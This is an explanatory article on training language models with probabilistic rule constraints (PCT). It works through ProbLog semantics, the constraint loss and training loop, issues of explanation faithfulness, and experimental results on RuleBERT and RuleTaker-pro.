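# Does training language models on probabilistic rules make their reasoning explainable?

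## Uncertain rules and what it means to explain an answer

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words or judge sentences. People want these models to draw conclusions from written premises, but many premises outside mathematics hold only some of the time. For example, it is useful for a doctor to know that a drug usually lowers blood pressure, but she cannot deduce from this what it will do to her next patient. Computer scientists write such premises as *probabilistic rules*, which are if-then rules that hold with a stated probability. Some papers call them "soft rules". A *hard rule* is an if-then rule with no exceptions.

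In *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2023) proposed Probabilistic Constraint Training (PCT), a way to train language models on probabilistic rules. PCT penalises a model when its probabilities for a rule's premises and conclusion do not fit the rule's probability. They report more accurate answers and also claim that the method makes a model's reasoning "more explicit and explainable". Whether that second claim is true depends on what counts as an explanation.

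### Dave is probably round

A short text gives one fact, that Dave is big, and two rules, that big people are usually green and that green people are normally round. How probable is it that Dave is round?

Nafar and colleagues assigned each of eight adverbs a probability: "always" (1.00), "usually" (0.90), "normally" (0.80), "often" (0.65), "sometimes" (0.50), "occasionally" (0.30), "seldom" (0.15) and "never" (0). They then built a dataset of such puzzles, RuleTaker-pro, in which the same rule can carry "usually" in one text and "seldom" in another. A model has to take the probability from the text it is given, because what it learned about big people elsewhere won't help.

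The text states that Dave is big, so that fact has probability 1. The rule about big people makes him green with probability 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, and the rule about green people then makes him round with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The conference slides for *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) show this chain next to its hard version, which has no adverbs, so Dave is simply round.

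"Dave is green" is an *intermediate fact*, a statement one must infer before reaching the final answer. *Reasoning depth* is the number of rule applications needed to reach an answer, so "Dave is green" is at depth 1 and "Dave is round" is at depth 2. The puzzles in RuleTaker-pro have depths of up to 5.

Now suppose Dave is also sad, and add the rule "Seldom, if someone is sad then they are round." Two paths lead to roundness, one through greenness (0.72) and one through sadness (0.15). Dave fails to be round only if both paths fail, which has probability (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.238. So he is round with probability 1 − 0.238 = 0.762. Nafar and colleagues class a puzzle as *complex* when two or more paths lead to some fact in it, and as *simple* otherwise. About a fifth of RuleTaker-pro is complex.

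### What ProbLog computes

Both figures come from ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic rules that De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007. Nafar and colleagues used ProbLog to work out the correct answers for RuleTaker-pro, so their models had to learn ProbLog's interpretation of "usually".

*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) sets out that reading, in which a ProbLog program defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. Each uncertain item is independently included with probability p or left out with probability 1 − p. Once these choices are made, an ordinary logic program remains, with exactly one set of consequences. The probability of the resulting world is the product of the probabilities of its choices. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) describes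 the same idea as a random selection of clauses from a logic program. KU Leuven's ProbLog tutorial *Tossing coins* explains that a rule with a probability attached is shorthand for an ordinary rule plus a hidden coin toss that determines whether the rule fires.

Dave's puzzle has three uncertain rules, hence three tosses and eight worlds.

| Big → green fires | Green → round fires | Sad → round fires | Probability | Is Dave round? |
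|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.108 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.027 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.153 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.012 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.068 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.003 | yes |
| no | no | no | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.017 | no |

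The five worlds in which Dave is round add up to 0.762. (The number of worlds doubles with every further choice, and Fierens and colleagues convert the program into a weighted logical formula that existing solvers can handle.)

*Bayesian Logic Programs* lists three assumptions behind the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), called *noisy-or*: each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect, the list of causes is complete, and whatever blocks one cause is independent of whatever blocks another. These assumptions can fail. In an example from *CP-logic* (2009), rain and a sprinkler each make something wet, one with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.9. When both are present, noisy-or gives 0.98, but the true probability in the example is 0.99.

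The sad rule raised the probability that Dave is round from 0.72 to 0.762, even though an English speaker who hears that sad people are seldom round will probably take Dave's sadness as a reason to doubt that he is round. In ProbLog, a rule describes one more way for its conclusion to come about, and KU Leuven's *Inhibition effects* points out that adding such rules can only increase probabilities. A programmer who wants sadness to count against roundness needs a rule with a negated conclusion.

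Even the plain chain, 0.90 × 0.80, makes unstated assumptions. Imagine a town with 100 big people, 90 of them green, and 450 green people in total, 360 of them round. Both rules hold exactly if they are read as statements about proportions. But the 90 green people who are not round might be the same 90 who are big. If the other ten big people are not round either, then nobody big is round and the right answer for Dave is 0. *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (2015) derives exact bounds for chains of this kind, and without further information they run from 0 to 1. If every green person is also big, the bounds narrow to 0.72 and 0.82.

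Two assumptions close the gap. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) studies a looser kind of link, in which one statement raises the probability of another, and shows that two such links chain if the end point is independent of the starting point given the middle. For Dave, the corresponding assumption is that, among green people, the big ones are round as often as everyone else. The 90% who are green then contribute 0.72. This doesn't determine how many of the remaining 10% are round. ProbLog sets that share to zero through its *closed-world assumption* that whatever the program does not imply is false.

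A dataset needs one right answer per question, and these conventions supply it. A model that answers 0.90 for "Dave is green" and 0.65 for "Dave is round" violates the conventions, but not necessarily the laws of probability.

### Where a step could be visible

ProbLog's steps are the computation that produces its answer, so changing the 0.90 in the program changes the answer. A neural network that has learned to give ProbLog's answers may or may not work them out this way.

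*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of combining logical rules with neural networks. Its example is an alarm that must go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A designer can treat the rule as a definition, so that one network estimates the probability of a burglary, another estimates the probability of an earthquake, and a logical layer computes the alarm from the two. This guarantees that the output obeys the rule. The designer can instead treat the rule as a constraint, letting networks predict all three events and penalising them during training when their predictions violate the rule. This makes the predictions more likely to obey the rule but doesn't guarantee that they will.

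PCT uses constraints during training. Nafar and colleagues start with RoBERTa Large, a 2019 language model already trained on general text, and *fine-tune* it, which means they train it further on a narrower task. Training adjusts a model to lower its *loss function*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the designers want. PCT adds the mismatch between related probabilities to that number. The fine-tuned model reads the facts, the rules and one statement, and returns a single probability for the statement. Nafar and colleagues stress that their models learn the reasoning during training "with no additional output". For the statement "Dave is round", a successfully trained model returns only 0.72, with no information about green.

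So anyone who wants to see the step through greenness has to go looking for it, and there are three places to look.

One can give the model the same text with the statement "Dave is green" and check whether it returns 0.90. If it does, the two answers are consistent. But they come from separate runs of the network, and the run that produced 0.72 may never have contained anything like 0.90.

RoBERTa as used in PCT writes nothing before it answers, but models that generate text can produce a *chain of thought*, a series of written steps that ends in an answer. The model produces the steps and the answer in the same run, and a person can read and follow them. However, the steps may not have contributed to the answer. A model might reach 0.72 without them and write out a multiplication because its training texts contained many.

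A researcher can also examine the network's *activations*, the numbers that its layers pass forward as it processes a text. The researcher can train a *probe*, a small model that estimates a quantity from the activations, and check whether they contain 0.90 while the network is processing "Dave is round". Finding 0.90 there doesn't show that the network uses it. Testing that requires a *causal intervention*, which means altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

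Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a model's reasoning without examining its internals. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which edit a model's input and compare its outputs measure only whether the model is consistent with itself. They say a faithful explanation requires consistency, but consistency is not sufficient because the pathways that produce the answer and the explanation "may not even share parameters". *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the model's output, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on that input. It adds that examining internals is not necessarily more reliable, since one well-known method for reading a model's knowledge from its activations often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Both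 points seem right. Editing the input can show that the model's answer about Dave's roundness depends on the word "usually", but not that the word affects the answer through an estimate of his greenness.

### Four ways for an explanation or an answer to be good

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how well it convinces readers, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged the field to distinguish the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

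An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that supplies a reason for each of a model's decisions. The reasons sound human because the generator learned from human ones, but nothing ties them to what the model did. In Dave's case, a model might learn that texts with one "usually" and one "normally" tend to have answers near 0.72, and then write out "0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72". The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't how the model got its answer. A full printout of the network's internal calculations would have the opposite problem, since it would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't persuade anyone.

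Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists usefulness separately, as utility. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its decision, but it picks random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation alerts them to errors, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

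The other two terms apply to the answers themselves. *Coherence* means that a model's probabilities for related statements obey the laws of probability. A model that gives 0.90 to "Dave is green" and 0.95 to "Dave is green and round" is incoherent, whatever the rules are. *Calibration* means that a model's stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. About 72% of the statements that a calibrated model rates at 0.72 are true.

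A model can be coherent but badly calibrated. For example, if it answers 0.45 for "Dave is green" and 0.36 for "Dave is round", its answers fit the rule that links them, since 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, but both are half what they should be. A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Nafar and colleagues balanced RuleTaker-pro so that the average correct answer is close to 0.50, so a model that answered 0.50 to every question would be nearly calibrated over the whole dataset, even though it would give 0.50 to "Dave is big", which the text states outright.

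Neither property says anything about how the model got its numbers.

### The claim, and what would bear it out

Nafar and colleagues hold that even when a model's answers are right, its reasoning remains inexplicable unless the model can provide the steps behind them. They write that their method "forces the transformer to follow coherent reasoning steps", and they call the resulting explainability "an inherent property and a byproduct" of the constraints. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this use of "inherent" three years earlier. Researchers had assumed that attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some words more heavily than others, was interpretable by nature, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone proves it, and that models said to have it should face the same tests as any others.

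In the Dave example, a model trained with PCT should answer close to 0.90 for "Dave is green" and close to 0.72 for "Dave is round". If explainability is a by-product of the constraints, the model should also do this more often than the same model trained without PCT. Passing these tests would show that the answers are consistent with one another.

It would not yet give anyone steps to read, because the model prints none. A person has to ask about greenness, and to do that she must already know that greenness links being big to being round. On a text with a dozen rules, most of them irrelevant, she supplies a good part of the explanation herself by knowing that link.

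Showing that the step produced the answer requires further evidence. One test is to replace "usually" with "seldom" in the rule about big people, which should lower the answer for green to 0.15 and the answer for round to 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. But a network that computes the two answers by unrelated routes could also pass. In a harder test, researchers leave the text unchanged, find the activations that represent 0.90 while the network is processing "Dave is round", and change them to represent 0.15. If the network uses its answer for green to compute its answer for round, the answer for round should fall from 0.72 to 0.12. Jacovi and Goldberg would not require a model to pass every time. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want to know for which inputs, and to what degree, an explanation holds, so the test would still be informative if a model passed on most questions at depth 2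 but few at depth 5.

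## Turning an uncertain rule into a training penalty

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the *gradient* of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This only works if the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If a rule counts only as obeyed or broken, a slightly better answer still breaks it, so the loss stays the same and the gradient doesn't show which way to move the weights. Training a model on rules therefore requires first turning each rule into a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.

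### Soft logic works for rules without exceptions

*Soft logic* does this for hard rules. It replaces "true" and "false" with numbers between 0 and 1, and it replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* to train networks that label the words of a sentence. In one of their examples, a word labelled as an organisation must also be labelled as a noun or a preposition. The network gives a probability for each label, soft logic combines the probabilities into a score for the rule, and the constraint is that this score must equal 1. The constraint is still hard, despite the name "soft logic", which they write "only gives a way to combine underlying probability values".

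There are several versions of soft logic. In the product version, the score of the rule "if p₁, …, pₙ then q" is

min(1, P(q) / [P(p₁) × … × P(pₙ)])

and the violation is the distance between this score and 1. Take the hard rule "if someone is green then they are round". A model that gives 0.90 to "Dave is green" and 0.45 to "Dave is round" gets a score of 0.5. If it raises roundness to 0.90 or more, the score is 1 and the penalty disappears. In other words, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises. That is right for a hard rule. If every green person is round, Dave can't be more likely to be green than round, but he can be more likely to be round than green, since something else might make him round.

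If the rule begins with "normally" (0.80), the correct answers are 0.90 for green and 0.72 for round. These give a score of 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8 and a violation of 0.2, so training would push a correct answer of 0.72 up towards 0.90. The formula doesn't include the rule's probability, so "normally green people are round" and "seldom are green people round" would produce the same penalty for the same answers. Nafar and colleagues conclude that soft-logic conversions "do not directly apply to probabilistic reasoning rules". This kind of soft logic comes from fuzzy logic, which logicians developed to handle vagueness (how tall is "tall"?) rather than uncertainty, as Derkinderen and colleagues point out.

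PCT requires a score of exactly 0.8 instead of 1, so P(round) / P(green) = 0.80. Multiplying both sides by P(green) gives the constraint PCT uses, P(round) = 0.80 × P(green). Requiring at least 0.8 wouldn't be enough, because a model that answers 1 for "Dave is round" would still pass.

### The PCT constraint and the loss

For a rule that holds with probability Pr, Nafar and colleagues require that

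|P(q) − P(p₁) × … × P(pₙ) × Pr| = 0

The left-hand side is the violation, a number between 0 and 1. Dave's puzzle has two such constraints, |P(green) − P(big) × 0.90| = 0 and |P(round) − P(green) × 0.80| = 0.

Another of their examples comes from RuleBERT, a 2021 dataset built from about 100 rules about people and their relationships. In the text, David is Ann's cousin and Mike is her child. Under one rule, cousins are spouses with probability 0.15, and under another, a spouse's child is also one's own with probability 0.90. "David is a spouse of Ann" should therefore get a probability of 0.15, and "Mike is a child of David" should get 0.15 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.135.

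Nafar and colleagues' conference slides show the soft-logic constraint next to their own. The new constraint adds the factor Pr and is also stricter. For a rule with "always", Pr is 1 and the constraint becomes P(q) = P(p), whereas soft logic also accepts a conclusion more probable than its premise. PCT thus assumes that nothing except this rule can make Dave round.

Subtracting instead of dividing keeps corrections from growing as the premise becomes less probable. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) examines the product version under its other name, the Goguen implication, and calls its derivative "not very useful". One problem is that while the conclusion is less probable than the premise, the score rises at a rate of 1 / P(p) as the conclusion's probability rises. With a premise at 0.05 the rate is 20, so the rules that matter least to a text can get the strongest corrections.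 In the PCT constraint the corresponding rate is always 1.

The full loss is

Loss = TaskLoss + Σ λⱼ × Cᵢ

Here TaskLoss measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, Cᵢ is the violation of constraint i, and λⱼ is the *multiplier*, or weight, for rule j, the rule that constraint i uses. All constraints that use the same rule share its multiplier. Nandwani and colleagues introduced this kind of sharing because one multiplier per constraint per training example would soon be too many. Sharing doesn't change what counts as satisfying every constraint, because violations are never negative and so add up to zero only if each one is zero.

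A simpler method is to choose one weight by hand and keep it fixed. Barthakur and Chamon (2025) object in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* that finding good weights takes trial and error, which becomes unworkable even with a moderate number of requirements and is worse when the requirements are equalities. PCT borrows a method that adjusts the penalty weights, called multipliers, during training. Each update changes the network's parameters to lower the loss and the multipliers to raise it. The loss rises with λⱼ at a rate equal to the violation of the corresponding rule, so λⱼ keeps growing until the model satisfies that rule.

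### The training loop

Nafar and colleagues set out the procedure in a 15-line algorithm. For each batch of data:

1. The model answers ordinary questions, and the program computes the task loss and its gradient.
2. During an initial warm-up, the program goes straight to step 5. After the warm-up, the model also answers a batch of constraint questions. To check the rule from green to round, for instance, it needs one answer for "Dave is green" and another for "Dave is round", both on the same text.
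3. For each constraint, the program computes the violation, multiplies it by the rule's current multiplier and adds the result to a running total. It then updates the multiplier.
4. The program computes the gradient of the total.
5. The optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights, takes one step using the gradients from both losses.
6. The program reduces α, a number that controls how fast the multipliers change.

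The warm-up lets the model learn some of the task before the penalties begin. Nandwani and colleagues do the same by keeping every multiplier at zero for the first iterations.

In step 3, the printed PCT algorithm doesn't match the body of the paper. The algorithm sets λⱼ ← α × l, where l is the violation, which discards the old multiplier. But in the body, Nafar and colleagues write that as training proceeds, the loss mainly affects "the rules with the highest accumulated λ". Nandwani and colleagues also accumulate the multiplier, adding α times the violation to its old value.

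Suppose that α stays at 0.1, the multiplier starts at zero and the program meets the same rule four times.

| Violation | Multiplier if overwritten | Multiplier if accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

An overwritten multiplier only reflects the latest violation. The penalty is then roughly α times the violation squared, where α is a weight chosen in advance. As the violation shrinks, so does the pressure to remove the rest of it, and the model can keep a small violation that slightly improves its performance on the task. An accumulated multiplier keeps growing as long as any violation remains, and by the fourth row it is 19 times the overwritten one.

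*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes adding each update to the multiplier's previous value as the standard scheme for training deep networks under constraints. Nandwani and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to a local solution of the min-max problem over weights and multipliers, but the proof relies on this accumulation and wouldn't cover a program that overwrites the multipliers.

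Barthakur and Chamon offer some evidence that the choice between fixed weights and accumulating multipliers matters in practice. They trained networks to solve an equation for how a flow carries a substance along, with equality constraints for the equation and for its boundary and initial conditions. The average error was 2.46% with fixed weights and 0.62% with accumulating multipliers. On a harder version, the errors were 56.0% and 30.7%, though results varied widely between runs. Physics equations are very different from sentences about Dave, so this shows only that the choice can matter a good deal.

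The values of α suggest that Nafar and colleagues may have accumulated the multiplier rather than overwriting it. They report values from 1.0 down to 0.001 for RuleTaker-pro, with smaller ones for deeper puzzles, and values of 0.01 and 0.001 for RuleBERT. No violation exceeds 1, so with α at 0.001 an overwritten multiplier could never exceed 0.001, which seems too small to change much. An accumulated one could grow over thousands of batches. The printed line may be missing "λⱼ +" on its right-hand side, but the paper doesn't settle the matter, so anyone who reimplements PCT from the algorithm alone may get a different method from the one behind the published results.

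Even with accumulation, PCT would differ from the theory of equality constraints in one way. Barthakur and Chamon keep the sign of each violation, so overshooting raises a multiplier and undershooting lowers it. PCT takes the absolute value, so under accumulation its multipliers could only grow. Barthakur and Chamon study equalities about averages, such as the rate at which a classifier approves members of a group, where it doesn't matter if individual errors cancel. The absolute value makes sense for PCT because it is meant to get the relation right in every text, and otherwise an answer that was 0.2 too high for Dave could offset one that was 0.2 too low for Erin. But it also means that Barthakur and Chamon's guarantees don't cover PCT. Those guarantees require that the constraints could still be met if their targets moved slightly up or down, and an absolute value can never meet a target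 below zero.

### Which answer the penalty changes

Nafar and colleagues work through an example about a rabbit. The text implies with certainty that the rabbit visits the lion, and a rule with probability 0.85 says that whatever visits the lion visits the mouse. (The rule's wording has "usually", which stands for 0.90 in the rest of the paper.) A model trained without PCT answered 1.00 for the lion, which is right, and 0.50 for the mouse, which should be 0.85. The violation is

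|0.50 − 1.00 × 0.85| = 0.35

Write p for the probability of the premise (the rabbit visits the lion) and q for that of the conclusion (it visits the mouse). Since q is too low, the violation is C = 0.85p − q, and its derivatives are

∂C/∂q = −1 and ∂C/∂p = 0.85

The violation falls by 0.01 if the conclusion rises by 0.01, and by 0.0085 if the premise falls by 0.01, so gradient descent does both. If the two probabilities could move independently and only the penalty acted on them, they would settle at about q = 0.70 for the conclusion and p = 0.83 for the premise. The violation would then be gone, since 0.83 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70, but the conclusion would still be too low, and the premise, which started out right, would now be too low as well. When the conclusion is too high, both signs flip, so the penalty lowers the conclusion and raises the premise. With several premises, the derivative for each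 is Pr times the product of the other premises' probabilities.

Losses based on hard rules have a similar problem. When a rule's premise already has a low probability, a model can improve its score on the rule by lowering that probability further. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this "implication bias" and finds that it is common in systems built on fuzzy logic.

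Lowering the premise's probability is sometimes correct. If all green people are round and Dave is clearly not round, he isn't green, and a model that assigns a high probability to his being green should lower it. But the penalty compares two of the model's own outputs without using the correct answers, so when the outputs disagree, it doesn't indicate which one is wrong. That information has to come from the task loss, and a model can bring the penalty to zero even when all its answers are wrong.

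The way the model computes probabilities partly protects the premise from the penalty. PCT adds layers to RoBERTa that produce a raw score, and a function called a *sigmoid* converts this score into a probability. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1, with a slope equal to the probability times one minus the probability. Suppose the model gives the premise about the lion 0.99 and the conclusion about the mouse 0.50. The conclusion's raw score then receives a gradient of size 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, while the premise's receives 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.008. The conclusion's gradient is about 30 times as large, so the penalty mostly changes the conclusion, which is the answer that needs correcting. This is one reason why the warm-up should help, because once the model has learned to give the stated facts probabilities near 1, the penalty won't easily lower them.

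Intermediate facts are less protected because many are uncertain. With a premise at 0.60, a rule at 0.85 and a conclusion at 0.30, the gradient is 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.20 for the premise and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the conclusion, so the penalty moves the premise about as readily as the conclusion. (The model's answers all depend on the same weights, so in practice changing one also disturbs the others.) These uncertain intermediate facts would have to be right for a reader to use them as an explanation.

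A designer could prevent this by treating the premise's probability as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so that only the conclusion's probability changed. The published PCT algorithm does not do this.

### What the model is given

To write the constraint for a rule, the training program needs the premises and conclusion that the rule connects in a given text, and the rule's probability. Nafar and colleagues take these from the dataset's *metadata*, a formal record for each text that lists the path to every fact that can be inferred from it. For Dave, the record links big to green and green to round.

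The model never reads this record, which affects it only through the penalty, so its input is the same in training and in use. After training, the program discards the constraints, and nothing checks whether new answers satisfy them. Derkinderen and colleagues see an advantage in such methods because a designer can train with complicated rules and still get answers quickly. Nafar and colleagues also want a model that can work in new domains where no formal rules are available.

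The penalty only compares the model's outputs with one another, so the constraint questions don't need known correct answers. Nandwani and colleagues therefore also apply their constraints to unlabelled sentences. PCT could in principle use unlabelled text too, but it would still need the path for each text. For RuleBERT, it would also need the record to get the rules' probabilities, because the sentences don't contain them.

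Without the record, a user of the finished model has to work out for herself that she should ask about greenness. She could run a program that extracts the facts and rules from the text and finds the path, but that program could also multiply 0.90 by 0.80, so she wouldn't need the model.

### When multiplying gives the wrong number

So far, each conclusion has had one path leading to it and independent premises. The PCT constraint can be wrong when either condition fails.

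In the earlier puzzle where Dave is both big and sad, he can be round because he is green or because he is sad, and ProbLog gives a probability of 0.762 that he is round. A constraint for each path would require P(round) to be both 0.72 and 0.15, which is impossible. With equal multipliers, any answer from 0.15 to 0.72 has a total violation of 0.57, while the correct answer has 0.042 + 0.612 = 0.654, so the penalty would push a model away from the correct answer. With unequal multipliers, the penalty is lowest at either 0.72 or 0.15, whichever belongs to the rule with the larger multiplier.

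Nafar and colleagues are aware of this and define their constraints mainly for simple puzzles, in which every fact has a single path. They keep the complex ones in the training and test data, and they treat success on these as a test of whether the model can generalise. A constraint for two paths is also easy to write, since one can replace the product with the noisy-or formula:

|P(round) − [1 − (1 − 0.80 × P(green)) × (1 − 0.15 × P(sad))]| = 0

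With green at 0.90 and sad at 1, this requires 0.762.

Premises with a common source are harder to deal with. Suppose that Dave is big, that big people are sometimes green (0.50), that green people are always cold and always quiet, and that anyone who is cold and quiet is always round. Dave is green with probability 0.50, so he is cold with probability 0.50 and quiet with probability 0.50. The PCT constraint for the last rule then requires

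P(round) = 0.50 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.25

But Dave is cold, quiet and round if he is green, and none of these if he isn't. The right answer is therefore 0.50, and the multiplication is wrong because it counts the same uncertainty twice.

Each fact in this puzzle has only one path, so the puzzle counts as simple under Nafar and colleagues' definition, and excluding complex puzzles wouldn't remove it. The two parts of the loss also conflict on such a puzzle, because the task loss uses ProbLog's correct answer of 0.50 while the constraint pulls towards 0.25. RuleTaker-pro contains rules with two premises, such as one about things that are "nice and round", but the problem arises only when the premises depend on the same uncertain step.

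No other formula for combining the two premises would solve this. If Dave is cold with probability 0.50 and quiet with probability 0.50, the probability that he is both could be anything from 0 (if the two never occur together) to 0.50 (if they always do). Nandwani and colleagues list two ways to score "and" in soft logic, which here give exactly these extremes: max(0.50 + 0.50 − 1, 0) = 0 and min(0.50, 0.50) = 0.50. The product, 0.25, is correct if the premises are independent. Each formula is right for some texts and wrong for others, because the separate probabilities of "cold" and "quiet" don't contain the information that both come from greenness.

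A method has to consider the facts together to get 0.50 here and 0.25 where the premises are independent. It can add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false facts in which Dave is both cold and quiet. ProbLog sums over its worlds in this way, and *semantic loss*, a penalty for hard rules, does the same over a network's outputs.

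## What the penalty changed in experiments

Nafar and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large with and without PCT on two datasets, RuleBERT and RuleTaker-pro. A rule's probability varies from text to text in RuleTaker-pro, but it is the same in every RuleBERT text, so a model can memorise it.

### The datasets

The RuleBERT dataset comes from *RULEBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) and uses 161 rules from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Under one rule, two people with a common child are spouses with probability 0.78. Only 11% of the 7,015 rules defined on DBpedia have a confidence above 95%. Questions that need a chain of rules draw on a pool of 64 and go up to depth 5. Nafar and colleagues put the number of rules at about 100. A model has to infer each rule's probability from the correct answers it sees in training.

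Nafar and colleagues made RuleTaker-pro from RuleTaker, an older dataset of puzzles whose rules have no probabilities, by putting one of their eight adverbs in front of each rule. A program draws a random number for each rule, picks the adverb with the nearest probability and uses ProbLog to compute the answer. If the answer is on the wrong side of 0.50, the program draws again to keep the dataset balanced. RoBERTa did slightly better with adverbs than with phrases such as "With the probability of 15%".

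The random numbers come from a bell curve so wide that many fall below 0% or above 100%. If the program follows the printed algorithm literally, about half the rules get "always" or "never" on the first draw. The answer is 0 if the only path to a conclusion contains a "never", and 1 if a path contains only "always" rules, so a model can get these questions exactly right without multiplying anything.

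### The scores

Two kinds of score appear in the results. *Accuracy* compares the model's answer with the correct one. Binary accuracy (BA) asks only whether both are on the same side of 0.50. Saeed and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, confidence accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it is within a set distance of the correct probability. Nafar and colleagues use distances of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.01, and call the scores CA25, CA10 and CA1. For "Dave is round", where the correct answer is 0.72, these are the answers that pass:

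| Score | Answers that count as right |
|---|---|
| BA | above 0.50 |
| CA25 | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| CA10 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| CA1 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

*Constraint satisfaction* (CS) compares the model's answers with one another. It is the share of constraints whose violation is below 0.25 (CS25), 0.10 (CS10) or 0.01 (CS1).

A model can satisfy a constraint exactly with wrong answers, such as 0.45 for "Dave is green" and 0.36 for "Dave is round". If it instead answers 0.85 and 0.80, both answers are within 0.10 of the correct ones, but the violation is |0.80 − 0.85 × 0.80| = 0.12, so the constraint fails at CS10.

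### RuleBERT models do not need the rules

Before adding PCT, Nafar and colleagues checked whether RoBERTa uses the rules in RuleBERT. They trained one set of models on the full texts and another on the facts alone. Each set had five models, with maximum training depths of 1 to 5, and they tested every model on questions at each depth. The models trained without the rules had higher binary accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of training and test depth. The largest gain was from 64.9% to 82.1%, and the largest loss was 2.1 points.

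Nafar and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa "is not using" the rules' text and has learned their probabilities from the facts and answers in the training data. This is a problem for any claim that the model reasons with the rules it is given. After enough examples, a model can learn that a cousin is a spouse with probability 0.15 and give that answer whether or not the text contains the rule. It may still combine memorised rules over several steps, but editing a rule in the text would not change its answer.

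The comparison shows that another model can do as well without the rules, but it doesn't quite prove that models trained with the rules ignore them. A more direct test would be to delete the rules from the test questions for a model trained on full texts and see whether its answers change.

The result also depends on how the models are trained. For these experiments, Nafar and colleagues froze 22 of RoBERTa's layers, so training could not change their weights. They report that the rules' text had no positive effect under Saeed and colleagues' original settings either, but their appendix shows that removing the rules under those settings lowered accuracy in 15 of the 25 combinations, raised it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. Models trained only to depth 1 did much better without the rules. Most of the drops in accuracy were among models trained on longer chains, and the largest drop was 10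 points. So some of these models may have made some use of the text.

### Gains on RuleBERT

The main PCT results on RuleBERT come from models that are never given the rules' text. The table gives their binary accuracy, averaged over the five training depths.

| Depth of the question | Without PCT (%) | With PCT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
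| 5 | 77.7 | 83.7 |

PCT makes almost no difference at depths 1 and 2, where accuracy falls in four of the ten combinations. At depth 5, it raises accuracy by six points on average. When the texts include the rules, PCT raises accuracy in 23 of the 25 combinations, so the benefit doesn't depend on removing the rules.

This pattern would fit PCT having taught the model to chain rules, but binary accuracy can't rule out that the model improved partly by answering "false" more often. Chaining uncertain rules multiplies several numbers below 1, so many deep conclusions end up below 0.50 and count as false. Saeed and colleagues found that a model they had trained on no chains did better on longer ones. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure for unbalanced data that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26 at depth 1 to 0.55 at depth 5. They explain that the model treated every conclusion it couldn't find in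 the text as false, which was often the right label at depth 5 because the conclusion's probability was low. PCT lowers a model's probability estimates on average, so part of its gain on deep questions may come from extra "false" answers. A narrower accuracy window would help settle this, but the depth-by-depth results for RuleBERT use only binary accuracy.

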